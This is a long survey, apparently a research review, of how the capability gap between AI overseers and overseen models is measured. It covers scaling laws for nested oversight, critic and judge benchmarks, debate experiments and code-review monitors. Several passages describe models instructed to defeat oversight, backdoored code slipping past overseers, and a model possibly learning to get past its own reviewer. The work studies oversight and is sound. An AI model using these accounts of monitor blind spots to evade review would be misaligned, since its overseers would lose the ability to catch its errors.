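Engels and colleagues studied four oversight games. In Debate, the overseer is a judge who picks between two answers after hearing a model argue for each. In Mafia, a party game, a group of players tries to identify the one secretly working against them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer decides whether a program has hidden behaviour. In Wargames, the overseer tries to contain an AI system in a role-played scenario, and a third model decides what happens.

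They used the fitted lines to estimate the success of *nested* oversight, which divides the gap between a weak model and a much stronger one into steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, until the chain reaches the target model. Each step is easier than overseeing the target directly, but every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

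Whether nesting helps depends on which role has the advantage when the two models are equally capable. With slopes of 1 and a general gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time if neither role has a head start. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed only 5.8% of the time, so nesting lowers the chance of success. If the game gives the overseer a head start of 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. Using three equal steps would lower this slightly, to 56%.

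For each game, Engels and colleagues looked for the number of steps, up to 20, that gave the best chance of success. At a general gap of 400 they obtained these estimates:

| Game | Overseer's task rating as general Elo rises | Overseen model's task rating as general Elo rises | Nested success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises more steeply | Rises | 13.5% |
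| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The percentages don't rank the four games by how well oversight works, because the games differ in how easy they are to win by chance. Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the other figures, but it is barely better than chance, since a judge who guesses would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random would almost never win.

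Backdoor Code and Wargames have almost the same success rate for different reasons. In Wargames, better overseers win more often while better opponents gain little, so progress in AI may favour the overseer. In Backdoor Code, progress favours the opponent, whose results improve steeply with capability. This improvement partly reflects ordinary programming skill. More capable models more often wrote programs that met the game's technical requirements, but their compliant programs were no more likely to get past the overseer than those of weaker models.

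These success rates are extrapolations. The models' Arena ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart, and Engels and colleagues assumed that the lines continue without leveling off at the top. Oversight would work better than estimated if the overseen models leveled off first, and worse if the overseers did. Engels and colleagues also didn't test a whole chain. Multiplying the chances of success treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one overseer misses may also be missed by the next. Finally, the models were instructed to defeat oversight, and a model trained to do so might behave differently.

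The estimates get worse as the gap widens. A shorter summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, reports that success falls quickly towards zero by a gap of about 1,000 points, though in the paper itself Debate levels off near 50%. The more durable result is that general capability carries over to overseeing, at a rate that varies from game to game. Predicting an outcome from the general gap also requires a slope and a starting point for each role.

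### What Arena votes measure

The general ratings in this study come from people's preferences. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor to Chatbot Arena writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The visitor does not have to check whether either answer is correct.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar site to compare ten models that AI agents had trained from the same base model. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. The model that scored best on a mathematics competition ranked eighth with human voters, partly because its long hidden reasoning sometimes left no room for an answer.

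When Huang and colleagues then adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the gap between the top and bottom models shrank from 365 points to 208. By the Elo formula, that raises the bottom model's expected share of wins against the top one from 11% to 23%. The ratings are based on only 795 votes, but they show that much of an Elo gap can depend on how the answers are presented.

Capable models may write clearer and more complete answers, so the adjustment may remove some real quality, and the smaller gap isn't necessarily the true one. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested this in *What Wins a Vote?* with about 127,000 votes from a French arena. For the 38 models that also had an ECI, the correlation between the arena and ECI rankings was 0.72. It was 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, a difference well within the margin of error, and 0.64 after also adjusting for length and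 language. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places without bringing the ranking any closer to measured capability.

Developers can also influence the ratings. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes an investigation by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best one. Engels and colleagues cite the same investigation and call Arena ratings an imperfect proxy for general intelligence. They suspect that human preferences explain why some of the weaker models didn't fit the expected curve in the counting game.

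Defenders of the broad view can reply that if Arena votes reward persuasive writing, a high rating may identify policies that human judges will find hard to resist. This reply applies only to the overseen model. The overseer's job is to notice errors, and a model can be popular with voters but poor at that. Arena Elo may therefore measure the policy's side of the gap better than the overseer's.

### When the tests are too easy

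Benchmarks with correct answers avoid the problem of preference, but they can fail to show a gap. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) reports that the leading models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Differences that small are within measurement error, so a judge and a policy chosen from that group would look equally capable even if one could solve much harder problems than the other.

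Saturation is common. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the saturation study found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Newer benchmarks were only somewhat less affected, with a rate of 43% for those less than two years old and 55% for those more than five years old. A test can also be too hard to distinguish two models. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-2 and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

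A composite scale reduces the problem by combining easy and hard tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, where a benchmark can still distinguish between models. But the scale is least reliable for the strongest policies, which most need overseeing. Few models do well on the newest and hardest benchmarks, so there is little data for estimating the difficulty of those benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates it.

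## The gap as a difference in skill at the task

An overseer that checks Python code needs to be good at Python. Its law exam scores and Arena ratings matter only as evidence of that skill, so it seems more sensible to test the overseer and the policy on the task itself. Such a test also captures the effects of specialised training, which parameter counts and general scores can miss.

Many studies take skill at the task to mean the solve rate. An overseer has a different job, which is to tell whether someone else's solution is right, and a critic also has to say what is wrong with it. People, too, can have one of these abilities without another. A reader can find the holes in a plot without being able to write a better one, and most of us can tell a cat from a dog without being able to explain how. In Elasky and colleagues' results, the critic-judge gap tracked the benefit of criticism but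 the difference in solve rate did not, which suggests that the distinction between these abilities matters in practice.

"Skill at the task" covers solving the task, telling right answers from wrong ones, and stating what is wrong with an answer so that someone else can check it.

### One model as policy and critic

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced a way to compare the three. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the narrator of a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The summary described the setting as a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game.

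Saunders and colleagues trained each model on several tasks at once, including writing summaries, predicting whether a summary had a flaw, and describing a flaw in words. The same model served as both policy and critic, so by design the two roles did not differ in capability, and there was no gap between them in size, compute or general score. The researchers expected any information the policy had about a mistake to be available to the critic too.

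Such a critic could still help people. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. Another labeller had deliberately put a subtle flaw in some of the summaries and recorded what it was. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them, with a standard error of about five points on each figure.

The planted flaws matter because labellers who see many critiques may accept bad ones, which would also raise the number of flaws they report. That doesn't seem to have happened much, since the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers'. However, the task was not hard. People need about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and labellers were instructed to read only as much of the text as necessary, so the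 critic may have made up for their limited attention more than for their limited ability.

Saunders and colleagues then had models of five scales, ordered by training loss, criticise summaries from models of every scale. Larger models' summaries were harder to criticise. Labellers found something to criticise in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in less than 70% of the best models'. Larger models were also better critics, and this effect was stronger than the first. When each model criticised its own flawed summaries, the share of critiques that people found helpful rose with scale.

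On this task, scaling up the policy and the critic together favoured the critic. The trend was less consistent on simpler, artificial tasks. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and they did not know whether it would hold under reinforcement learning.

### Three abilities on one scale

The grid of critics and policies doesn't show whether a critic points out every flaw it can detect. Answering this requires a common scale, since a solve rate and a share of helpful critiques are not comparable. Saunders and colleagues measured each ability by the quality of the answers it leads to:

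- *Generation* (G) is the average quality of a single answer from the model.
- *Discrimination* (D) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the model thinks less likely to have a flaw.
- *Critique* (C) is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a checker decides how valid and serious the critiques are, and the experimenter keeps the answer with the less serious fault.

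Choosing the better of two answers in this way is called best-of-2 sampling. The three gaps are differences between the results:

GD = D − G, GC = C − G, CD = D − C.

A positive GD gap means the model can detect when its answers are poor. A positive GC gap means its critiques help a checker choose better answers. A positive CD gap means the model can detect some faults that its critiques don't convey.

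Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 60% of the time, so G is 60%. If it answers twice, both answers are right 36% of the time, both are wrong 16% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. Choosing between the answers affects accuracy only in these mixed pairs. If the model's predictions pick the right answer in three quarters of the mixed pairs, D is 36 + 36 = 72%. If its critiques lead the checker to the right answer in two thirds of them, C is 36 + 32 = 68%. The GD gap is then 12 points, the GC gap 8 and the CD gap 4.

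Unlike a plain detection rate, this method compares two answers to the same question, so a model can't score well merely by recognising which questions are hard. But the size of the gap also depends on the policy's solve rate. If the policy were right 95% of the time, only 9.5% of pairs would be mixed, and even a perfect discriminator would have a GD gap of less than five points. A small gap can therefore mean that the discriminator is poor or that the policy rarely produces mixed pairs.

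Saunders and colleagues measured the gaps on summaries, with people as checkers, and on four synthetic tasks, with a program that knew the truth. The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap varied:

| Task | What a critique has to state | CD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising one aspect of a text | Any flaw in the summary | Positive |
| 3-SAT: choosing true/false values that satisfy a logical formula | A clause that the values don't satisfy | Positive |
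| Adding two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two words in the wrong order | Negative |
| RACE: reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its correct answer | Negative |

Saunders and colleagues suspected that a negative gap arises because the checker compares each critique with the truth, though they did not test this. A model can allege a fault it is unsure about and rely on the checker to determine whether it is real, but the discriminator gets no such help. This explanation is simpler than supposing that a model can explain faults it can't detect. The checker's help is a bias if the aim is to measure the model's own knowledge, but a critic working with a competent human judge would have the same advantage.

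The positive gap on summaries is the more worrying result. OpenAI took it to mean that the models detected problems that they couldn't or didn't articulate. Saunders and colleagues themselves raise a less worrying possibility. A discriminator might recognise the writing style of a labeller whose summaries often have flaws, and mark a summary down without detecting any particular flaw for the critic to articulate.

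On summaries, the gap between critique and discrimination stayed about the same as models grew. It may have shrunk with scale on most of the synthetic tasks, but it grew on RACE. Overall, there was no clear trend of critique catching up with discrimination. The checker did better with eight critiques per answer than with one, but still seemed to do worse than the discriminator.

### Training a better critic of the same size

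The 2022 models learned to criticise by imitating people. Two years later, further training produced CriticGPT, changing the model's skill as a critic without making it larger. McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and reinforcement learning trained the model to write critiques like those they ranked highly.

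The inserted bugs gave contractors something definite to look for when they compared critiques. Contractors agreed with each other less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on that code did much worse.

To estimate the size of the improvement, McAleese and colleagues trained a family of models with different amounts of pretraining compute. CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model it was compared with had the same pretraining, but the researchers estimated that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had trained on.

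Reinforcement learning alone also made CriticGPT more cautious. Its claims were more often correct, but it could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore added a search procedure that generates 28 candidate critiques and picks one based on its reward model score plus a bonus for each passage it criticises. With a larger bonus, the critic finds more real bugs but also reports more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could not say which setting would be best for training a policy. Because a critic's detection rate depends partly on the setting its operator chooses, comparing two critics on that rate alone can be misleading.

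Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of it not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors working without critiques did so in only 6% of cases. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had already flagged a problem.

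### Where critics stand in 2026

Recent benchmarks make it possible to see the three abilities separately in current models. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair had one correct and one buggy design, and the reviewer saw only one at a time. Six of the 12 show the range:

| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
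|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 is a slightly stronger reviewer than Claude Haiku 5.5 by detection rate, but it also rejects most of the correct designs, so its verdict is weak evidence of whether a design is correct. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports the same trade-off in software. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 29.3% of the bugs in a code review test and the larger Sonnet 4.6 found 24.8%, but a higher share of Sonnet's reports were correct (55.8% against 48.6%).

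Mahmud also checked the explanations and found that when a reviewer rightly called a design buggy, it identified the real defect 94% of the time. The exceptions came mainly from weaker reviewers. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. A model that rejects many designs will flag many buggy ones without correctly explaining their faults, and the judge who reads its critiques will look in the wrong place.

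In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had caught during review or after the code was merged. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of these bugs in its first five comments, while Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

The reviewers failed mostly at diagnosis. Across six frontier models, they opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what it was supposed to do. The test doesn't penalise false alarms, so the figures don't show how many of the other comments were worth reading.

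In other settings, detecting the problem is the harder part. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) gave 11 models requests for recommendations that rested on a faulty premise. For example, a user wants a book with a font larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. On average, the models detected the problem only 51.5% of the time. When they detected it, they scored 0.84 out of 1 for identifying the cause. The instructions may explain much of this reversal. Yang and colleagues asked their models to review code, whereas the *RPCBench* models were asked for recommendations and had to raise the problem unprompted.

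A critic can even point to the right passage without being able to tell whether it contains an error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) compares models' verdicts on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. On one dataset, the passage that models cited in the flawed note overlapped with the erroneous sentence 69% of the time, compared with 12.6% for random guessing. But models often called both notes wrong, and in 38% of those cases they cited the relevant sentence in both. A benchmark with only flawed notes would have counted such a critic as successful.

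These scores also depend on the prompt. Mahmud's standard format required a verdict and then a reason. When GPT-4.1 had to trace the design step by step first, its accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. In Naik, Shabadi and colleagues' *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models were up to about 10% less accurate than frontier models at checking competition proofs, and up to about 25% less consistent. Better prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. So part of a measured gap in skill may come from a prompt that suits one model better than the other.

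Prompting is a limited remedy because it can require knowing which errors to look for. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a judge model detected between 31% and 90% of the arguments that left out a necessary premise, depending on its instructions. A prompt that described the possible types of error raised the detection rate by 48 percentage points without causing more false alarms. Telling the judge specifically to look for omissions added another 11 points, but it raised the false alarm rate from 20% to 50% and made the judge worse at finding other kinds of error.

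### When nobody has the answer key

All these measurements require someone to know which answers are wrong. That is the main weakness of defining the gap by skill, because oversight matters most on tasks where nobody knows. Sandwiching avoids this problem only while some expert can still provide the answers.

Even where experts can check a model's answers, the work is slow and they make mistakes. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that labeling the steps in frontier models' answers to recent mathematics problems took more than 500 hours of human work. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) used experts to audit six physics benchmarks and found that 63% of the error cases examined were due to errors in the benchmarks themselves.

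A faulty answer key is especially damaging in a test of critique, because it marks correct critics as wrong. Mahmud found that six of the original 120 "buggy" designs had no logical faults and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed. All 12 models had correctly approved one of the six.

When errors are inserted deliberately, as they were for CriticGPT, their locations are known, but they may be easier or harder to find than real ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and only 9 of 504 inserted ones. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) raises the concern that errors inserted by a language model may be of a kind that language models easily notice. But the bugs that contractors wrote for CriticGPT were harder for people to spot than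 the natural ones that contractors had already caught. A critic's score on inserted errors therefore needs to be checked against real errors before it is treated as a measure of skill at the task.

Unfamiliar errors may be the hardest to include in a test. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a standard model-based checker caught 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The two it missed contained rigorous-looking false claims from mathematics largely unfamiliar to the model. Ten proofs are too few for a reliable rate, but they illustrate how a good score on familiar material could overstate a critic's skill at the frontier of research.

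Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, tried to rank models without an answer key. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered each other's and criticised the answers. An answer counted as correct if no critic raised an objection that held up. When the model judges disagreed about an objection, a person decided, but needed to check only the specific claim, such as whether a counterexample really refuted a step. The ranking of the models as answerers agreed well with their results in mathematics competitions.

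Marro and colleagues considered scoring critics separately but gave up the idea because, when an answer survived criticism, the method could not distinguish an easy question from an error the critic had missed. To assess the critics, they used GPT-5.4's judgements as a substitute for an answer key. The critiques agreed with those judgements 88% to 96% of the time, depending on the critic, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. This suggests that errors are easier to catch than to avoid, if GPT-5.4 was right about which answers contained them.

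Saunders and colleagues had already seen a reason to value critiques when labels are missing. If a security vulnerability is common but undiscovered, people labelling code as safe or unsafe will mark the vulnerable programs as safe, and a discriminator trained on their labels will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability, and a person who had never thought of it could then verify that it was real. A benchmark built from the old labels would count that critique as a false alarm.

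## The gap as a difference in information, tools and thinking time

How well a model checks an answer depends partly on which documents it can read, which programs it can run and how many tokens it may use. If only one of two copies of a model has the source article, only that copy can reliably catch a misquotation, even though both have identical parameters and would get the same scores on any benchmark.

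The best argument for defining the gap this way is that developers often use one model as both policy and critic. A company that wants a good reviewer is likely to choose its best model, which is also the model that writes the answers. The gap in size or general score is then zero, and stays zero however capable the model becomes. Any advantage the critic has must come from its task and from the information, tools and time it is given. An overseer can also change these conditions. A company can't quickly make its human reviewers more intelligent, but it can give them a test server or an extra hour.

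A gap in resources can favour either the critic or the policy. Experimenters usually withhold resources from the judge to make it weaker, while developers of working systems give the critic extra ones to make it stronger.

### Hiding the article from the judge

Early debate experiments with language models relied mainly on one kind of gap. The debaters had read a story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted from it. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether the results would hold for other gaps. All nine of their tasks offered two possible answers, but they differed in what the judge could see:

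- In three *extractive* tasks, the debaters had an article and the judge did not. The debaters could quote from it, and a program checked that each quoted passage was really there.
- In five *closed* tasks, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same question and nothing else. The judge was at a disadvantage only if it was a less capable model.
- In one *multimodal* task, the questions included images, which both sides could see.

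GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, appeared in the first two groups. In its extractive version, the debaters also had an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides, and four models took turns as judge. The table compares their accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they answered alone, without the article:

| Judge | Extractive tasks (article hidden) | Closed tasks (nothing hidden) |
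|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Debate better | Debate worse |

The last row is the most useful here because the judge and the debaters were copies of one model. Debate helped the judge when the debaters had information it lacked, and hurt when they didn't. The debaters' extra information is the most likely reason the results differed, although the questions differed too.

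Every judge, including Gemma 7B, the weakest, did best when it read the article directly. Hidden information may therefore be a poor stand-in for a gap in ability, since a method that helps a judge who lacks a document may not help one who has read it and still can't judge the answer. A defender of the stand-in can reply that some documents are too long for the judge to read. A person with an hour to review a million lines of code, for example, won't see most of it.

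When a text is hidden from the judge, a verified quotation can supply a fact it lacked, but when nothing is hidden, the judge has to follow the reasoning. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts by Gemini Pro 1.5 on a logic task and traced 11 of them to the judge's logical errors. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. They also cite earlier work on the reading task, in which verified quotations helped judges more on their own than when combined with arguments. Experiments that hide a text may therefore test mainly whether a judge can use evidence.

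When Kenton and colleagues asked these judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed the same or fell. The researchers suspect that weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. The judges predate models trained specifically for long reasoning, so the result may not apply to newer judges.

### A calculator for one side

Kenton and colleagues left the study of unequal access to tools for later work. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, tested a simple version with grade-school maths problems. They gave a calculator to some of the models that argued for an answer, but never to the judge, GPT-4o mini.

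They also questioned the usual practice of scoring such experiments by comparing the judge's accuracy with and without help. If the judge can't see the article, a debate gives it information as well as criticism, and accuracy doesn't separate their effects. A judge that approves everything can also score well on accuracy. In one of Kenton and colleagues' set-ups, where the model could choose which answer to defend, such a judge would have scored 88% on the extractive questions.

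Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. They have it argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, and record how far the judge believes it each time:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after hearing the model argue for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after hearing the model argue for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 1 in both cases, so the difference is 0. (Their experiments use a version based on squared errors, because a logarithm becomes infinite when a probability is zero.)

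By this measure, debate gave models the strongest incentive to be truthful. Consultancy did worse than a judge who answered without the model's help. The test was small, with 100 questions and one judge, and it mainly compared methods of oversight, so it does not isolate the effect of the calculator. A calculator is also only a slight advantage on problems that the stronger models could mostly solve without one. The scoring method matters more for this definition of the gap because it allows a fair comparison between a judge who lacks information and one who has received some of it from the policy.

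### The model that reviews its own code

In OpenAI's Codex, where one model both writes and reviews the code, the critic gets the extra resources. Earlier automated reviewers mostly received only the diff (the lines a change adds or removes), perhaps with a little surrounding code. This kind of review is fast, but a change can look correct and still break something elsewhere that depends on it.

Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, neither of which CriticGPT had. The reviewer then caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Catching more issues normally means raising more false alarms, so improving on both looks like an increase in ability, but the model was the same. Further training on code review improved the results again, so the final product's quality came from both the training and the added access and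 tools.

Trębacz and colleagues point out that the reviewer still lacks information about what the developer intended and often can't reproduce the full environment in which the code will run. The automated checks that OpenAI uses in training can have extra information about the task, so they don't have to infer the developer's intent. The same model can therefore have more information as a critic in training than in deployment.

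How much time the human judge has also matters. In a talk on the project, Trębacz described rejecting some of the reviewer's comments at first and realizing only after an hour of investigation that they were right. A developer with five minutes to check would have recorded those comments as false alarms.

A reviewer that uses the same model as the author might be worse at finding the author's mistakes. On Codex's own pull requests, 46% of review comments led to a code change, compared with 53% on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. They also want to know whether checking keeps its advantage over writing and whether the model learns to get past its own checks, but they acknowledge that there is "no clean direct measurement of this".

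The two percentages are weak evidence on that point because they cover only the comments the reviewer made. If Codex started writing bugs that its reviewer couldn't detect, the reviewer would not comment on them, and the 46% might not fall. The two groups of pull requests may also differ in difficulty, or in how readily their authors accept suggestions.

In a separate experiment, Trębacz and colleagues varied the reviewer's thinking time. They collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then measured how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex found with different token budgets. It caught a large share of the serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens that the author model had used. A bigger budget mainly reduced false alarms. Their explanation is that writing a correct change can require a broad search, whereas showing that one is wrong may take only a good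 guess about the problem and a test of that guess.

This advantage was less secure on the model's own code, where the detection rate fell faster than on human-written code as the budget shrank. A reviewer with a small budget that looks adequate on human code may therefore miss more in code written by its own model. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. Shared blind spots could also contribute. The test included only problems that an earlier model had already found, so the results don't show how many bugs both generations missed.

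### Filtering a critic's advice

*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a critic monitors a coding agent, the policy, and sends it advice. The critic has fewer tools and less information than the agent. The agent can open files and run tests, while the critic can only read the record of what the agent has done, with older parts shortened or left out.

Even so, the critic can notice things the agent has missed. In one run, the agent searched a codebase eight times with an option its search tool did not support. Each search came back empty, and the agent had suppressed the error message that would have shown why. The critic explained the problem and suggested a different command, which found the right file on the next turn. The agent then completed the task, which it had failed in all three attempts without a critic.

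Much of the system exists to block bad advice. Software discards a proposal if it raises a new issue while an earlier one is still open, or if it repeats recent advice. In a separate call, the critic model then checks whether the evidence supports each remaining diagnosis and whether the correction is necessary. A similar check determines when an issue is resolved.

Mei and colleagues tested the audits with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic and Qwen3.8-27B as the policy. The figures are the policy's solve rates:

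| Benchmark | No critic | Critic without audits | Critic with audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 65.9% | 68.5% | 73.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software) | 75.3% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSWE (long engineering tasks) | 32.4% | 36.9% | 41.3% |

Without the audits, the critic lost about two thirds of its benefit on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. The difference on SWE-Bench Pro was within the variation between runs. An experimenter who removed the audits could easily conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor critic for this policy.

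Weaker critics depended more on the filters. When policies criticised themselves, only about a third of their proposals passed the filters, compared with most of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.5-9B proposed corrections to its own work at more than twice the rate that Claude did, but after filtering, the two gave advice at similar rates.

With this help, a model could usefully criticize its own work. Qwen3.8-27B gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE from its own criticism, compared with 8.9 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Mei and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the framework, since the critic had no knowledge that the policy lacked. But some of the gain may come from the extra computation used for self-criticism, because the policy working alone was not given an equal amount.

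The filters evened out how often the critics intervened, but that did not make their advice equally good. On the two benchmarks where Qwen3.5-9B could solve anything, it gained at most 2.7 points from its own criticism and at least 12.4 from GPT-5.6 Sol's. A good framework brought a competent model's self-criticism fairly close to a stronger critic's, but it left a wide gap for a weak model. Mei and colleagues did not run the audit test with a weak critic, so we do not know how much of the gains from self-criticism came from the filters.

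### Longer reasoning and more votes

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) found in *Aletheia* that whether a weak overseer can catch up by thinking more depends on how it has learned to think. They trained models to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five, without running any of them. Random guessing would succeed about 32% of the time.

The task shows how much a tool can matter. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests, so an overseer who could run those tests would be right every time. The scores measure how well an overseer does without running them.

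In the full training method, the model reasoned at length before each verdict, learned from both its right and wrong verdicts, and trained on verdicts it had just produced rather than on a fixed collection. Venkatkrishna and colleagues removed these three features one at a time, then tried to make up for the loss by having the model judge each list up to eight times and taking the most common verdict.

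Extra votes did not close the gap. With one attempt, the fully trained 14-billion-parameter model averaged 80.5%, while a version trained only on its correct verdicts averaged 67.2%. Even with eight votes, that version scored below 80.5%. Models trained without long reasoning gained almost nothing from voting.

Training a model to reason for longer was much more effective. Average accuracy with a single attempt rose with the number of tokens that the model could use for each verdict in training:

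| Token limit in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 37.8% | 51.3% | 62.7% |
| 8,192 | 42.6% | 56.8% | 68.9% |
| 16,384 | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |

The 7-billion-parameter model with the longest reasoning limit did slightly better than the model twice its size with the shortest limit. Longer reasoning can therefore offset a difference in size, but the smallest model gained much less from it than the largest did.

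*Opera* and *Aletheia* also use computation differently. A critic in *Opera* reviews work in progress, so each review can draw on new error messages and test results, while additional votes in *Aletheia* all use the same evidence. This may partly explain why additional computation helped more in *Opera*, though the tasks and models also differ.

These verifiers' scores depended less on the strength of the policy than on how close the wrong programs were to being correct. The best verifier scored 88.0% on programs from weak models and 83.7% on programs from stronger ones. It scored 66.8% when the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests instead of at most half. All the problems came from programming competitions, where tests can settle what is correct with a certainty that ordinary software doesn't allow.

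### When the set-up changes the ranking

Changing the set-up can even reverse the ranking of two models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Models play through a *harness*, which The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines as the software that controls a model's tools, memory between requests and context.

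ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other, called a provider adapter, uses features built by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter. The model scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). His post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard harness.

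An experimenter who wants the weaker of these two models as a judge would choose Astra based on the standard scores. Claude looks weaker if its 79% is compared with Astra's adapter score of 100%. However, only Astra has its developer's memory features in that comparison, so it can't show which model would be ahead if both had them.

The effect of thinking time depends on the harness as well. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for an earlier version of the model at several levels of reasoning effort:

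| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

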